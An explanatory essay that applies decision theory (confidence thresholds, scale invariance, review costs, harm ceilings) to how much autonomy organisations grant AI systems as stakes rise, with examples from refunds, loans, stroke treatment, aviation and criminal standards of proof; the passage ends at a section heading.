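# Should permission to deploy AI tighten or loosen as the stakes of a task rise?

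## What does it mean to tie an AI system's permission to the stakes of a task?

An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide how much the system may do before a person steps in. Most organisations use some kind of *tiering rule*, which sorts tasks by how much damage an error could do and gives the system less freedom in the more serious classes. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and developers publish similar advice for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A system's *permission* is how far it may go in a task. The *stakes* are how much depends on a decision, counting the benefit of getting it right as well as the harm of getting it wrong.

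When a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never arrived and asks for $40 back, the stakes are low. An AI agent can look up the order, check the tracking and issue the refund, and a mistake would lose the shop or the customer $40. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, by factors such as reversibility and financial impact. It recommends human oversight for large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

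The stakes are higher for a loan. If the lender approves $20,000 for someone who defaults, it loses much of the money. If it turns down someone who would have repaid, it loses the interest, and the applicant may lose the van their new business depended on.

Another example is the emergency treatment of ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A clot-dissolving drug can restore the flow, but it can also cause bleeding inside the skull. The review *Acute ischaemic stroke* reports that in the first trial to show a clear benefit, from 1995, 43% of treated patients improved, compared with 27% on placebo, while 2.9% died of bleeding, compared with 0.3% on placebo. Total deaths did not differ significantly. Delay reduces the benefit. In pooled data from eight trials, the drug multiplied the odds of a good outcome by about 2.5 when patients received it within 90 minutes, but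 by only 1.3 when they received it between three and four and a half hours.

Suppose an AI system reads the scan and the notes and concludes that the patient should get the drug. The high stakes are a strong reason to restrict the system, because a mistake could kill the patient, but also a strong reason to let a good system act, because holding back a correct answer could kill or cripple the patient. The case for letting it act has become stronger as models have improved. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared a language model with board-certified physicians at three points in emergency care, from triage to admission, and the model performed better. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55% of the physicians'. Those figures measure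 diagnosis, not the choice of treatment, and a nearly correct diagnosis can still lead to the wrong drug.

### Levels of permission

Between "never" and "go ahead" lie several intermediate arrangements. The refund makes them easy to picture.

| Permission | What the AI system may do | The refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | Nothing in this task | A clerk handles it without the system |
| Advising | Recommend, while a person decides and acts | The system suggests paying; the clerk decides and pays |
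| Acting after approval | Prepare the action and complete it once a person agrees | The system fills in the payment; the clerk approves it |
| Acting under monitoring | Act at once, while a person watches and can step in | The system pays; the clerk follows the log and can halt it |
| Acting alone | Act with nobody watching the individual case | The system pays and nobody looks |

Engineers have drawn up such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a similar scale. For AI agents, the framework borrows a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant,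 approver or observer.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, narrow job. Tiering permission by stakes depends on this separation, because if autonomy simply came with ability, nobody could grant it for handling refunds and withhold it for stroke cases.

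Their advice on where to use each level mostly follows the usual pattern. They think the operator role, with the user in charge throughout, suits high-stakes expert work, and the approver role suits work with many lower-stakes decisions. They allow an exception when the material is too complex for the user to handle, because the user's involvement may then add errors that the agent would have avoided on its own.

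### The two errors

Any single decision to let the system act or hold it back can turn out in four ways.

| | The system's action would be right | The system's action would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The system acts** | Gain of B | *Wrongful action*: loss of H |
| **The system is held back** | *Missed benefit*: B forgone | Loss of H avoided |

B is the gain from a right action and H is the loss from a wrong one, both measured against what would happen if the system did not act. Something usually happens anyway. In a hospital, a doctor would usually make the decision, perhaps some minutes later, so without the system the patient misses out on the difference between its prompt, correct answer and whatever the doctor does.

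The harm from wrongly acting is much easier to see than the harm from wrongly holding back. A lender has a file on every borrower who defaulted, but no record of the repayments that rejected applicants would have made. A patient who bleeds after an AI-ordered injection will prompt an inquiry, while a patient who stays paralysed because the system had to wait for a signature looks much like any other patient with a bad stroke. This may be partly why tiering rules so often consider only the harm from acting.

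### Probability, calibration and expected value

Nobody knows beforehand which column of the table a case belongs in, so a rule for permission has to use *p*, the probability that the system is right about that case. An average test score is only a rough guide to *p*. A model that gets 67% of emergency diagnoses right might be right almost every time about broken hips but only about half the time about chest pain.

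Many systems can report how confident they are, but these reports help only if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. A calibrated system need not be accurate or able to tell which cases it can handle. For example, a system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help pick out the cases it can handle. Calibration is also hard to achieve. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong.

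*Expected value* combines the probability with the gains and losses. It is the average result over many similar cases:

expected value of acting = p × B − (1 − p) × H

Not acting is the baseline, so it scores zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lender makes $1,500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on one that ends in default. If the system is right about 90% of the applicants it wants to approve, each approval earns an average of 0.9 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 10,000, or $350. If the system still reports 90% but is right only 80% of the time, the average becomes 0.8 × 1,500 − 0.2 × 10,000, a loss of $800 per loan, while the lender still forecasts a profit.

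The result also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The figures above include only the lender's. Including the applicants' as well would raise B by the value of the loan to people who repay it, and raise H by the harm that default does to people who cannot.

### More serious mistakes, more certainty

The intuition behind most tiering rules is that the worse a mistake would be, the surer one should be before acting. Its classic source is Rudner (1953), *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, which argues that ethics enters into science itself and not only into the choice of what to study. Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How sure the scientist needs to be will "depend on how serious a mistake would be". We want a great deal of confidence that a drug does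 not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we can manage with less confidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects.

Tomašev and colleagues apply much the same idea to AI agents. They would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible effects. In fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, they would grant access only for the current task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. Their particular worry here is that an outsider could trick an agent into misusing valid credentials.

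A decision can go wrong in two ways, but Rudner's slogan refers only to "a mistake." In the drug example, the mistake is passing a poisonous batch. The opposite mistake, throwing away a good batch, hardly matters there because the factory can presumably make another. If that batch were the only supply for patients who would die without it, demanding ever more confidence would also lead to deaths, and we couldn't tell from the slogan when to stop. The slogan is even less helpful when benefit and harm grow together. If they grow by the same factor, the required confidence does not change at all.

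The omission is more the slogan's than Rudner's. His general statement refers to mistakes in "accepting or rejecting" a hypothesis, and one of his footnotes quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman on the need to judge "which of these two errors is most important to avoid". But the same footnote shows how easily one error can be overlooked, because it explains a 5% significance level as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty. Strictly, the level limits only how often a test rejects a true hypothesis, not how often it lets a false one stand. A researcher who moves from 5% to 1% with the same sample will reject fewer true hypotheses but let more false ones stand.

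Stroke medicine offers a counterexample to the usual reading of the slogan. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran et al., 2026) recommends the clot-dissolving drug for eligible patients with disabling symptoms and advises against it for those with mild, non-disabling ones. In a trial of patients with mild symptoms, 78% did well on the drug and 81% did well on aspirin. The drug still carried a risk of bleeding, with little benefit to offset it. So doctors give a risky drug more readily to patients with more to lose, because it can also help those patients more.

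Rudner's argument concerns the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act on a claim. The *burden of proof* is about who must supply that evidence and who loses if it falls short. Writers often use the second phrase for the first idea. For example, in a passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, the philosopher Heather Douglas tells scientists to weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". Even when the standard is fixed, the burden can decide whether a system is used. If a hospital and a regulator agree that a stroke system may act if it is right 95% of the time, but nobody has tested it yet, it stays off if the hospital has to prove it good enough and runs if the regulator has to prove it too weak.

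### How sure, how much evidence, and who decides

"Be more careful when more is at stake" can mean demanding a higher probability before acting, gathering more evidence first, or passing the decision to someone else. People tend to treat these as the same advice, but in an emergency they can call for different actions.

A doctor can be right to treat a suspected stroke while still in some doubt about the diagnosis, so the required probability is below 100%. Some patients who seem to be having a stroke are really having a migraine or a seizure, and faster treatment means that more of them get the stroke drug unnecessarily. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept this because only about 0.5% of such patients have bleeding after the drug.

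More evidence would reduce the doubt, but collecting it takes time that the patient does not have. The guideline tells doctors not to wait for blood counts when nothing in the patient's history suggests a clotting problem. It allows an MRI scan to look for tiny earlier bleeds only if the scan delays treatment by ten minutes at most, which it describes as implausible in routine practice. A plain CT scan is usually enough. For patients treated between four and a half and nine hours after onset, however, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the same guideline, supports the drug only for selected patients who meet criteria on advanced imaging. A stroke is as grave at six hours as at one, but the chance that the drug will help is different, and so is the chance that a further scan will change the decision.

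Patients normally give consent themselves. When a patient cannot and no legal representative is immediately available, Prabhakaran and colleagues consider it justified to proceed without consent, because the benefit is proven and time is short.

A rule that a human must approve every high-stakes AI action determines who decides, but it makes the decision more likely to be right only if the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce. Feng and colleagues warn that approval can turn into "meaningless rubber stamping". Review also takes time and money, and when a patient is having a stroke, the delay alone may do more harm than the review prevents.

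The problem remains even if the system only reports a probability and a person makes the choice. Rudner considered a similar proposal, in which scientists state how probable a hypothesis is and society decides whether that is probable enough. He answered that stating a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Likewise, a doctor who reads "90% likely to be a stroke" on a screen and acts on it is relying on the system's calibration, whether or not anyone at the hospital has checked it.

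## How sure must we be before letting an AI system act, and does that change with the stakes?

A doctor who trusts an estimate that a patient is 90% likely to be having a stroke still has to decide whether 90% is high enough to act on. That depends on how much a right action gains and how much a wrong one loses, and the doctor can use simple algebra to calculate the minimum probability from those two amounts.

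### The confidence threshold

Letting the system act is better than not acting when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (B + H) > H. Dividing by B + H leaves p on its own:

p > H / (B + H)

The fraction on the right is the *confidence threshold*. The lender in the earlier example gains $1,500 from a good loan and loses $10,000 on a bad one, so its threshold is 10,000 / 11,500, or about 87%. That is why it made money with a system that was right 90% of the time and lost money with one that was right 80%.

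Equivalently, the odds of being right, p / (1 − p), must exceed H / B. For the lender, that threshold is about 6.7 to 1, because one default wipes out the profit on about 6.7 good loans.

The formula can give a low threshold. Suppose a clot-dissolving drug does ten times as much good for a patient with a stroke as harm to a patient with a migraine. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, and a doctor who waited for 90% would leave many treatable patients untreated.

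Machine learning has used this rule for decades. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the loss from a false positive divided by the combined losses from a false positive and a false negative. It credits the rule to Elkan, who wrote *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). A false positive is a wrongful action and a false negative is a missed benefit, so the fraction is again H / (B + H). The threshold is 50% when the two losses are equal, so a program that picks the more likely answer is treating both errors as equally bad, even if its designers didn't intend that.

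Now suppose the lender moves from $20,000 loans to $2 million loans, and both the gain and the loss become a hundred times as large. The threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,150,000, which is still 87% because the factor of a hundred cancels. This property is called *scale invariance*. Switching the lender's accounts from dollars to cents also multiplies both figures by a hundred, and it gives the lender no reason to approve different loans.

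*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a more general version, which starts from four losses, one for each combination of decision and truth. The choice between decision rules depends only on a single ratio derived from these losses, not on their overall size.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, applied the point to criminal trials. Courts and textbooks often defend the demanding standard of proof by pointing to the high stakes for an innocent defendant. Kaplow replied that high stakes make mistaken acquittals worse too. Scaling up the consequences of both errors equally, he wrote, "has no effect on which way the scale tips". He also compared trials with surgery for a very serious condition. He thought it would be absurd to decide in advance that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one who didn't need it. A doctor would weigh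 how much the operation helps the people who need it against how much it harms the people who don't.

Kaplow's own model goes beyond a single decision and counts how the threat of liability deters harmful acts and discourages harmless ones. The result still holds in that model, but only if penalties grow in proportion to the harms and the private benefits. If only the harm of the offence grows, the best threshold falls because preventing the offence is worth more. In the notation used here, B has grown and H has not.

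Scale invariance concerns the threshold, not the size of the losses, and the lender's mistakes now cost $1 million each. But if one such default would bankrupt the lender, the true loss has grown more than a hundredfold, and the threshold rises.

### When harm and benefit grow at different rates

The threshold H / (H + B) equals 1 / (1 + B/H), so it rises when B/H falls, which happens only if H grows proportionally faster than B.

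If the benefit B and the harm H both equal 1 when the stakes *s* equal 1, the threshold starts at 50%. If B then grows in proportion to *s* while H grows as *s* to the power of 1.5, at *s* = 100 the benefit is 100, the harm is 1,000 and the threshold is 1,000 / 1,100, or about 91%.

| Stakes (s) | B and H both grow as s | H grows as s^1.5, B as s | B grows as s^1.5, H as s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
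| 100 | 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99% | 1% |

If H grows faster than B, raising the stakes from 100 to 10,000 cuts the tolerable error rate from one in 11 to one in 101. If B grows faster, a system that is right only one time in ten should still act at s = 100, because it gains 1,000 when right and loses 100 when wrong.

The certainty required before letting an AI system act rises only if the possible harm grows proportionally more than the benefit. Suppose the possible harm of a task rises from $100 to $5,000 while its benefit rises from $10 to $1,000. The threshold falls from 91% to 83%, because the benefit has grown a hundredfold and the harm only fiftyfold. A manager who looked only at the dollar increases, $4,900 in harm and $990 in benefit, might well want more certainty instead.

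Many arguments for tightening permission as stakes rise rest on an unstated assumption that the benefit of acting stays fixed. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that rely on facts they stored in earlier sessions. For example, an agent can reasonably use a delivery address saved sixty days ago to send routine printed documents without checking it, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They prove that as the loss from a wrong action rises, with everything else unchanged, the best choice can move from going ahead, to checking first, to declining.

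For example, suppose the address has a 28% chance of being wrong, declining to ship costs $10, and a $1 check gives the right answer 90% of the time. If a misdelivery would cost less than about $17, the agent should ship without checking. Between $17 and $206, it should check first. Above $206, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address has a 4% chance of being wrong, and shipping to it would save too little to cover the check.

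All of this assumes that the cost of declining stays at $10. That cost is the missed benefit, and a more valuable parcel usually matters more to the person waiting for it. If declining cost $100, the agent should keep checking the address, and shipping whenever the check confirmed it, as long as a misdelivery would cost less than about $2,380. Wang and colleagues state that they vary only the cost of error, so this is not a flaw in their proof, but it limits how far the proof applies to tasks where both costs rise.

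Some of the disagreement about stakes is only about what the word means. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of AI tools that do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Its "stakes" parameter is the extra value of a correct answer over the user's other option, divided by the cost of error, so a low value means high stakes. Doubling both amounts leaves the stakes unchanged. Stakes rise only when errors become costlier relative to benefits, so the user must then require more certainty. This makes "high stakes need more certainty" true by definition, but it doesn't settle how much certainty is needed in an emergency where the benefit and the harm are both large.

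### When the alternative is a person

So far we have assumed that if the AI system doesn't act, nobody does. In most workplaces, somebody else would do the job. Let q be the probability that this alternative is right, whether it is a person working alone or a person reviewing the system's proposal, and let k be what it takes in time, money and delay. We now measure both B and H against nobody acting.

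Value of the AI system acting alone: p × B − (1 − p) × H

Value of the human alternative: q × B − (1 − q) × H − k

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (q − p) × (B + H) − k, so letting the AI system act alone is better when

(q − p) × (B + H) < k

The sum B + H appears because turning a wrong action into a right one both avoids the loss and secures the gain. Alpay and Alpay (2025) also value extra reliability as the gain from success plus the loss from failure in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, a mathematical model of how people adopt AI agents.

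Suppose review costs $20 a case and the two options differ in accuracy by one percentage point. The table shows how much better off per case the organisation is with review.

| B + H | Gain from review if the human is one point more accurate | Gain from review if the AI is one point more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$18 | −$22 |
| $2,000 | $0 | −$40 |
| $20,000 | +$180 | −$220 |
| $200,000 | +$1,980 | −$2,020 |

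Human review becomes worthwhile at $2,000 if the human is more accurate than the AI system. If the AI system is more accurate, review is never worthwhile, and requiring it does more damage as the stakes rise, because higher stakes magnify the advantage of whichever is more accurate.

The inequality can also be written as a threshold for the AI system, p > q − k / (B + H). Scale invariance breaks down here because B and H have grown while the cost of review has stayed at $20. The fraction shrinks and the threshold rises, so higher stakes justify a stricter rule even when benefit and harm grow together. But the threshold never rises above q, the accuracy of the human alternative, so if the AI system is at least that accurate, no increase in stakes can justify handing the decision to a human.

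*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same limit for software that reads figures off invoices and bank statements. Review saves money only if the software's accuracy is below 1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). Suppose a check costs $2 and still leaves 1% of figures wrong. If an error costs $10, review is worthwhile only for figures that are less than 79% likely to be right. If an error costs $1,000, the cut-off rises to 98.8%. It can never pass 99%, however much an error costs. If an error costs $2 or less, review never saves money.

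The original threshold of 87% still applies alongside this one. If the AI system and the loan officer are each right about 80% of the applicants they want to approve, the AI system is cheaper, but neither should approve loans because both fall short of 87%.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer replaces a wrong action with a right one, but many reviewers can only approve or refuse. Refusing a wrong action avoids H without gaining B, and refusing a right one loses B. Suppose the lender's system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer stops half of the bad loans and 5% of the good ones. On an average loan, the reviewer prevents $500 of losses and forgoes $67.50 of profit, so the lender could pay up to about $430 for each review. A more cautious reviewer who stops the same bad loans but 40% of the good ones forgoes $540, which leaves the lender worse off even if the review is free. If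 the loans were a hundred times larger, the first reviewer's net benefit and the second's net loss would both grow a hundredfold.

In practice, neither k nor q − p is fixed. Each review takes up a reviewer's paid time and also delays every case behind it in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in a model of people checking AI output. In the model, the level of risk that justifies a check rises as the harm from queueing grows, and falls as the harm from undetected errors grows. An organisation that reviews everything therefore increases the delay caused by each review, including the reviews that matter most.

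The accuracy gap varies by type of action, and an organisation can measure it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes an experiment on agents in a simulated online shop. Each time an agent proposed to use a tool, the researchers flipped a coin to decide whether to review the step first or execute it directly, then compared how often the whole task succeeded. For an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on average across steps that only looked up information. It did help with steps that looked up account details, so an organisation that reviewed all look-ups, or none, would miss that difference.

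A knowledgeable reviewer doesn't necessarily add anything either. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves that consulting a person is valuable only if what they know could change the action. Suppose the lender's system puts an applicant at 97%, and the loan officer's knowledge could move that figure only to somewhere between 92% and 99%. The officer knows something that the system doesn't, but that whole range is above the 87% needed for approval, so the lender approves the loan either way and has paid for the officer's time without benefit.

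### Two cost models for AI agents

Two published models of when to use an AI agent point in opposite directions as failures become more costly. The formulas above show why.

Alpay and Alpay compare an agent that carries out a task with a chat assistant that helps the user do it. The agent is preferable if its reliability exceeds the chat assistant's by at least K / C, where K is the value of the extra time and friction involved in using the agent and C is the average cost of a failure. Suppose the agent adds $20 per task, perhaps because somebody has to supervise it. If a failure costs $200, the agent must be at least ten percentage points more reliable than the chat assistant. If a failure costs $20,000, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Because a few very costly failures raise C, they conclude that such failures favour adopting agents earlier.

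That conclusion holds only if the agent is both more expensive to use and more reliable. If the agent saves $20 instead, K is negative. The agent can then be ten points less reliable than the chat assistant when a failure costs $200, but only a tenth of a point less when it costs $20,000, so the rule becomes stricter as stakes rise. In both cases, higher stakes bring the required reliability closer to the alternative's, from above if the agent costs more and from below if it costs less. The comparison also omits the value of success, which Alpay and Alpay include elsewhere in their model. Including it would make the divisor B + H instead of the cost of failure alone, and the required reliability would be closer to the alternative's at every level of stakes.

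Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reach the more familiar conclusion. Their model finds the best share of an agent's actions, a, to leave unreviewed. Each reviewed action costs c, and each unreviewed action causes an average harm of h. The harm rises with the unreviewed share because one error can feed into the next, at a rate β:

cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

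The cost is lowest when the unreviewed share, a, equals (c − h) / (2 × β × h), where c is the review cost and h is the harm, or zero if h is larger than c. With β set to 1.5, the paper reports that the best unreviewed share is 0.78 for a low-stakes agent, 0.08 for a medium-stakes agent and 0 for a high-stakes agent. It describes harm in the low-stakes case as a third of the review cost, but that ratio gives a share of 0.67, and 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.30. The figure of 0.08 does follow from the stated ratio of 0.8. The paper stresses that the shape matters more than the numbers, and that nobody has yet estimated the parameters from a real deployment.

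Autonomy falls to zero as the stakes rise, however, because the model assumes that the cost of review stays fixed and that reviewed actions cause no harm. Its reviewers never approve a bad action, block a good one or take too long. If review instead leaves an average loss of r per action, including the benefits it delays or refuses, the best unreviewed share becomes (c + r − h) / (2 × β × h). If that loss is twice what the unreviewed agent would cause, as it might be when approval is slow in an emergency, the best share settles at about a third as the stakes rise. If the loss is less than the unreviewed agent would cause, autonomy still falls to zero, and the original advice is right.

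Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge part of the gap, noting that some of an agent's actions benefit outsiders and that a complete account would include those benefits. A complete account would also include the benefits that the organisation itself presumably bought the agent to obtain.

### Rules that cap expected harm

Safety engineers often use a simpler rule that leaves benefits out on purpose. They set a ceiling on expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity:

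(1 − p) × H ≤ ceiling

The tolerable probability of failure is then the ceiling divided by H, so a failure that is ten times as severe must be a tenth as likely. This *harm-only rule* always tightens as severity rises, however the benefit changes.

Aviation is the best-known example. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) describes an "inverse relationship between the probability and the severity" of each failure in a large aeroplane. Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still links the two. For small aeroplanes, the agency's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) sorts failures into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A minor failure might give the crew slightly more to do. A catastrophic one would probably kill several people on board, or kill or incapacitate a pilot, and usually destroy the aeroplane.

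According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator's conditions for vertical take-off aircraft allow a minor failure a probability of one in a thousand, but a catastrophic failure, in the most demanding category, a probability of only one in a billion. If the limit on expected harm is the same for both, the regulator is in effect treating a catastrophe as a million times as bad as a minor failure.

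Acting is worthwhile exactly when expected harm is below the expected benefit, p × B, so a harm-only rule matches the full calculation if its ceiling equals p × B. For a very reliable system, p is close to 1, so p × B is almost the same as B. A single ceiling for every class of severity therefore assumes that a right action is worth about the same in every class. It also assumes that not acting is safe and leads to no loss that the system could have prevented.

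Those assumptions are fairly reasonable inside one aeroplane. The classes sort the ways the same machine can fail, and the benefit at risk is the same flight whichever part breaks. Leaving benefits out also lets engineers concentrate on failure rates, which they can estimate, instead of arguing about what a flight is worth.

The assumptions are weaker when the rule decides whether a pilot gets a piece of equipment at all. The FAA divides small aeroplanes into four certification tiers and allows a higher probability of catastrophic failure in the lower three. It reasons that new displays and navigation equipment can reduce a pilot's workload and make flying safer, but that a single strict standard would make them too expensive for much of the fleet. Pilots would keep flying with their old instruments, and some would presumably have accidents that the new ones could have prevented.

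Some proposals for governing AI agents consider the harm a wrong output could cause but not the benefit of a right one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10 by the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, and its autonomy from 1 to 5, but neither scale accounts for the value of a right output. Direct control of a trading system with no human confirmation scores 10 for impact. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* compares expected losses to decide when review is worthwhile, but it also sets a maximum error rate for each type of critical figure. Software that exceeds any of these limits may not process documents automatically, however well it does elsewhere.

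AI tasks differ in their benefits much more than the parts of one aeroplane do, so a single ceiling on expected harm can be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. Suppose a company limits expected harm to $100 per action. For a task with a benefit of $100 and a possible harm of $10,000, the system must be right 99% of the time, which is almost the same threshold as the full calculation gives when it weighs expected benefit against expected harm. For a task with a benefit of $10,000 and a possible harm of $1 million, the full calculation still gives 99%, but the ceiling requires 99.99%. The company would therefore forbid a system that is right 99.9% of the time, even though it would be worth $8,990 per action on average.

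The same ceiling on expected harm is far too lax when the benefit is only $1 and the possible harm is $10,000. A system that is right 99.5% of the time causes $50 of expected harm per action. That is well under the ceiling, so the company would let the system run and lose about $49 per action on average.

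## Should more serious criminal charges need stronger proof?

A criminal court also has to decide whether to act on uncertain evidence, and it can make two kinds of error. Convicting an innocent person corresponds to a wrongful action. Acquitting a guilty one corresponds to a missed benefit, because the public loses whatever good the punishment would have done. Both errors are worse in a murder trial than in a shoplifting trial, yet most legal systems officially apply the same standard of proof in both trials. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, finds this odd, because in ordinary life people want to be surer before they divorce than before they buy a biscuit.

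### From Blackstone's ratio to a percentage

In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Two centuries later the legal scholar John Kaplan turned this kind of comparison into a probability, in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, gives his formula:

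standard of proof = 1 / (1 + cost of a false acquittal / cost of a false conviction)

If a false conviction is ten times worse than a false acquittal, the standard of proof is 91%, from the same confidence threshold H / (B + H) with H = 10 and B = 1. Voltaire's preferred ratio of two to one would give 67%. *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman, 2017) quotes Benjamin Franklin's ratio of a hundred to one, which gives 99%, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides's ratio of a thousand to one, which gives 99.9%.

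Kaplan's formula includes only the two errors. Laurence Tribe in 1971, Erik Lillquist in 2002 and Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, all argued that correct verdicts matter too. Their version needs a value for each of the four possible outcomes:

standard of proof = (TA − FC) / [(TC − FA) + (TA − FC)]

TA and TC are the values of a true acquittal and a true conviction, and FA and FC are the values of a false acquittal and a false conviction. TA − FC is H, society's loss when a court convicts an innocent person instead of acquitting them. TC − FA is B, society's gain when a court convicts a guilty person instead of acquitting them.

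Lillquist suggested values of 0 for a true acquittal, 1 for a true conviction, −1 for a false acquittal and −10 for a false conviction. H is then 10 and B is 2, so the standard is 10/12, or 83%. This is lower than Kaplan's 91% because Lillquist counts convicting a guilty person as a benefit in itself, in addition to the benefit of avoiding a false acquittal.

Other values for the correct verdicts change the answer much more. Jellema reports that Laudan and Saunders collected proposals that all treat a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal, and found standards ranging from 55% to 95%. If we keep Lillquist's other figures but value a true conviction at 7, the standard falls to 10/18, or 56%. If we instead value a true acquittal at 9 and a true conviction at 0, it rises to 19/20, or 95%.

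Blackstone's ratio therefore can't determine the standard by itself. Subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's values doesn't change the differences between outcomes, so the standard is still 83%. But a false acquittal now scores −11 and a false conviction −20, so the ratio between them is less than two to one. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The ratio makes sense only if it compares differences. For example, it could mean that convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting them loses ten times as much as convicting a guilty person gains. The standard is then 91% again.

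### Can one standard suit every crime?

Scale invariance would justify a single standard if moving from theft to murder multiplied both H and B by the same factor. Ross replies that it would be "a great coincidence" if this held for every type of crime. The harm of a false conviction depends largely on the sentence. The harm of a false acquittal depends on other things, including how likely the offender is to reoffend, how many other people the punishment would have deterred and, for those who value retribution, how much the offender deserved to be punished.

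Repeat offending isn't always more common for more serious offences. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross cites figures from England and Wales in which about 30% of people convicted of knife crimes had committed similar offences before. Only about 4% of rape convictions over a five-year period involved someone with a previous rape conviction, although rape is generally the graver crime.

A fixed standard of proof can still work if the harms of false convictions and false acquittals don't rise in exact proportion. A false conviction that is seven times worse than a false acquittal gives a standard of 88%, and one that is fourteen times worse gives 93%. A jury could hardly apply the difference. Legislators also set longer sentences for more harmful crimes, so the two harms probably rise roughly together across many ordinary offences. A fixed standard becomes a serious problem only when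 one harm grows several times faster than the other.

Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, argues that this happens with repeat offenders. He estimates that a guilty serial offender who is acquitted will commit 1.2 serious crimes in the three years or so he would otherwise have spent in prison. Laudan sets the harm of a false conviction at 2.2, counting 1 for the innocent prisoner and 1.2 for the crimes the real culprit commits while free. Kaplan's formula gives 2.2 / 3.4, or 65%. For first-time offenders, who reoffend about a third as often, it gives 2.2 / 2.6, or 85%. Laudan would keep the usual standard for first-time offenders and lower it for serial ones, accepting more false convictions as a result.

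Laudan's figures depend heavily on how he counts harms. The real culprit also stays free if the court acquits the innocent defendant, so the 1.2 crimes should count against a wrongful conviction only if an acquittal would lead the police to catch the culprit. Without them, the standard for serial offenders falls to 1 / 2.2, or 45%, below the standard in an ordinary civil case. But Laudan also treats three years in prison for an innocent person as no worse than one serious crime. If it were ten times as bad, the standard with the 1.2 crimes included would be 11.2 / 12.4, or 90%, and the case for a lower standard would largely disappear.

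Terrorism raises a different problem because there is a limit to how severely courts can punish. Someone who kills two people may already get the maximum sentence, so a court can't punish someone who kills two thousand much more harshly. The harm of a false conviction (H) therefore stops growing, while the harm of freeing a guilty person (B) keeps rising. If H stays at 10 and B rises from 1 to 20, the standard of proof falls from 91% to 33%. Some writers also want a lower standard for sexual offences, where convictions are rare, because they hope more convictions would deter more offenders.

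Ross rejects all these arguments because they could lead a court to convict people of murder on weaker evidence than it needs for petty theft, perhaps even people who are more likely innocent than guilty. He finds that "unpalatable" and concludes that courts should not set a standard of proof by adding up harms and benefits.

This is an appeal to intuition, and someone who favours the calculation could reply that it rarely gives that result. Moving from a small fine to life imprisonment makes a false conviction thousands of times worse. For murder to need less proof than theft, the harm of freeing a guilty person would have to grow by an even larger factor. That could happen with mass terrorism but seems much less likely with an ordinary murder.

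### Ross's one-way standard

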